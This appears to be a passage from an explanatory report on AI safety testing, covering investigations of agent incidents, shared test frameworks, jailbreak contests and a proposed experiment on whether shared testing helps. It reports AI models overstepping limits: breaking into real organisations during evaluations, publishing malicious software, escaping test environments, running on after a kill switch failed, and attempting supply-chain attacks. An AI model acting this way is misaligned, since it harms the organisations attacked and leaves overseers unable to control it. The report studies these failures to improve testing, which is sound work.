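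The investigation had serious limits. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of the non-profit Redwood Research were initially given two days at OpenAI, later extended to six, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt wrote that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, and that good methods for overseeing groups of AI agents did not yet exist. A count of messages is easy to check against a log, so the investigators' figures are probably more reliable than their view of the motive of the agents they were investigating.

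Companies other than OpenAI also lost control of their tests. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some as early as April. A malicious software package that one of the models published ran on 15 systems. By the end of September, Google and Meta had also confirmed that models had escaped their test environments, though Fladgate does not say what either company's models did next. On 20 September, an automated kill switch failed and a model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

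Independent testers have had the same trouble. AISI disclosed that during a routine hacking evaluation, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. Its later inquiry examined why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they trust. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. These simulations can help to anticipate a repeat of the real incident, but they came too late to predict it.

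Nobody yet knows how common such incidents are. Fladgate cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which agents had exceeded acceptable limits. California's lawsuit mentions 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of agents in tests. The two figures probably measure different things, and without a common definition they do little to show whether tests are becoming safer.

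Several breaches in a few months raise the question of whether the companies shared a contractor, but Fladgate's account of the breaches names none. Irregular, a security firm, has worked with AISI on how much computing power hacking tests need. That work is not evidence that Irregular was involved in any of the breaches, and its involvement has not been established.

A common supplier would still make simultaneous failures more likely. Suppose three developers build their own test environments, and each has a 5 per cent chance of accidentally leaving a route to the internet. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all three environments leak is 1 in 8,000. If all three use copies of one supplier's environment, that chance is 1 in 20. The average number of leaks is the same in both cases, but with a common supplier the leaks happen together, which is when investigators and defenders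 are least able to cope. However, the supplier can also correct the mistake for all three customers at once.

If a shared framework included a good rule about containing agents, it would protect every company that followed it, but an omission would leave all of them exposed. The tested models also share weaknesses. In both Gray Swan contests, attacks that defeated the most resistant models usually worked on many others, so the same malicious email might fool both a shop's main model and its backup from a second supplier.

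### The comparison that nobody has made

No study has yet isolated how sharing a framework affects safety. The developers that take part are mostly large and face more public scrutiny, so they might have made their systems safer anyway. They also release new models every few months, with different training, filters and monitoring. If a model becomes harder to jailbreak after its maker adopts a framework, any of these changes could be the cause.

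Comparing subjects within one company removes some of these differences. AISI made this kind of comparison and found that defences improved most against biological misuse. But companies gave that subject more money and attention as well as more shared testing. AISI adds that misuse may be easier to block in a subject with few legitimate uses, because refusing requests inconveniences fewer people.

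UK AISI and CAISI could already make a better comparison with data from the second Gray Swan contest. Each participating developer received the attacks that contestants had used on its own models, but not those used on competitors' closed models. Some of the attacks a developer never received also worked on its models when the researchers reran them. The two institutes have the full set, so they could try both kinds on the developer's next model. If that model blocked 90 per cent of the attacks the developer had received and 60 per cent of the others, sharing attack data had probably helped. However, the two groups of attacks might differ in other ways, and the test would not measure how well the model blocks new attacks.

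A randomised experiment would be more convincing, as it was for pollution audits in Gujarat. There are too few leading developers to divide into two groups, but there are plenty of businesses like the shop. Researchers could recruit 600 of them and give half a shared framework. The other half would get the same money and testing time but design their own tests. Without equal budgets, researchers couldn't separate the benefit of the shared framework from the benefit of more testing.

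Each link would have its own measure:

- **Finding:** how many distinct flaws each shop's testers report
- **Fixing:** how many of those flaws the shop repairs within 60 days
- **Holding:** whether the repaired agent resists new attacks from a team that does not know which group the shop belongs to
- **Predicting:** whether shops with better test results lose less money to improper refunds over the next six months

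With 300 shops in each group, the researchers would have about a four in five chance of detecting a fall from 30 to 20 per cent in the share of agents that the new attacks defeat. They would need more shops to detect a smaller benefit. The results might not apply to a developer testing whether a model gives help with biological weapons, where harm is too rare to count over six months. Researchers would have to rely on the first three measures for such risks and could not check the last one against real losses.
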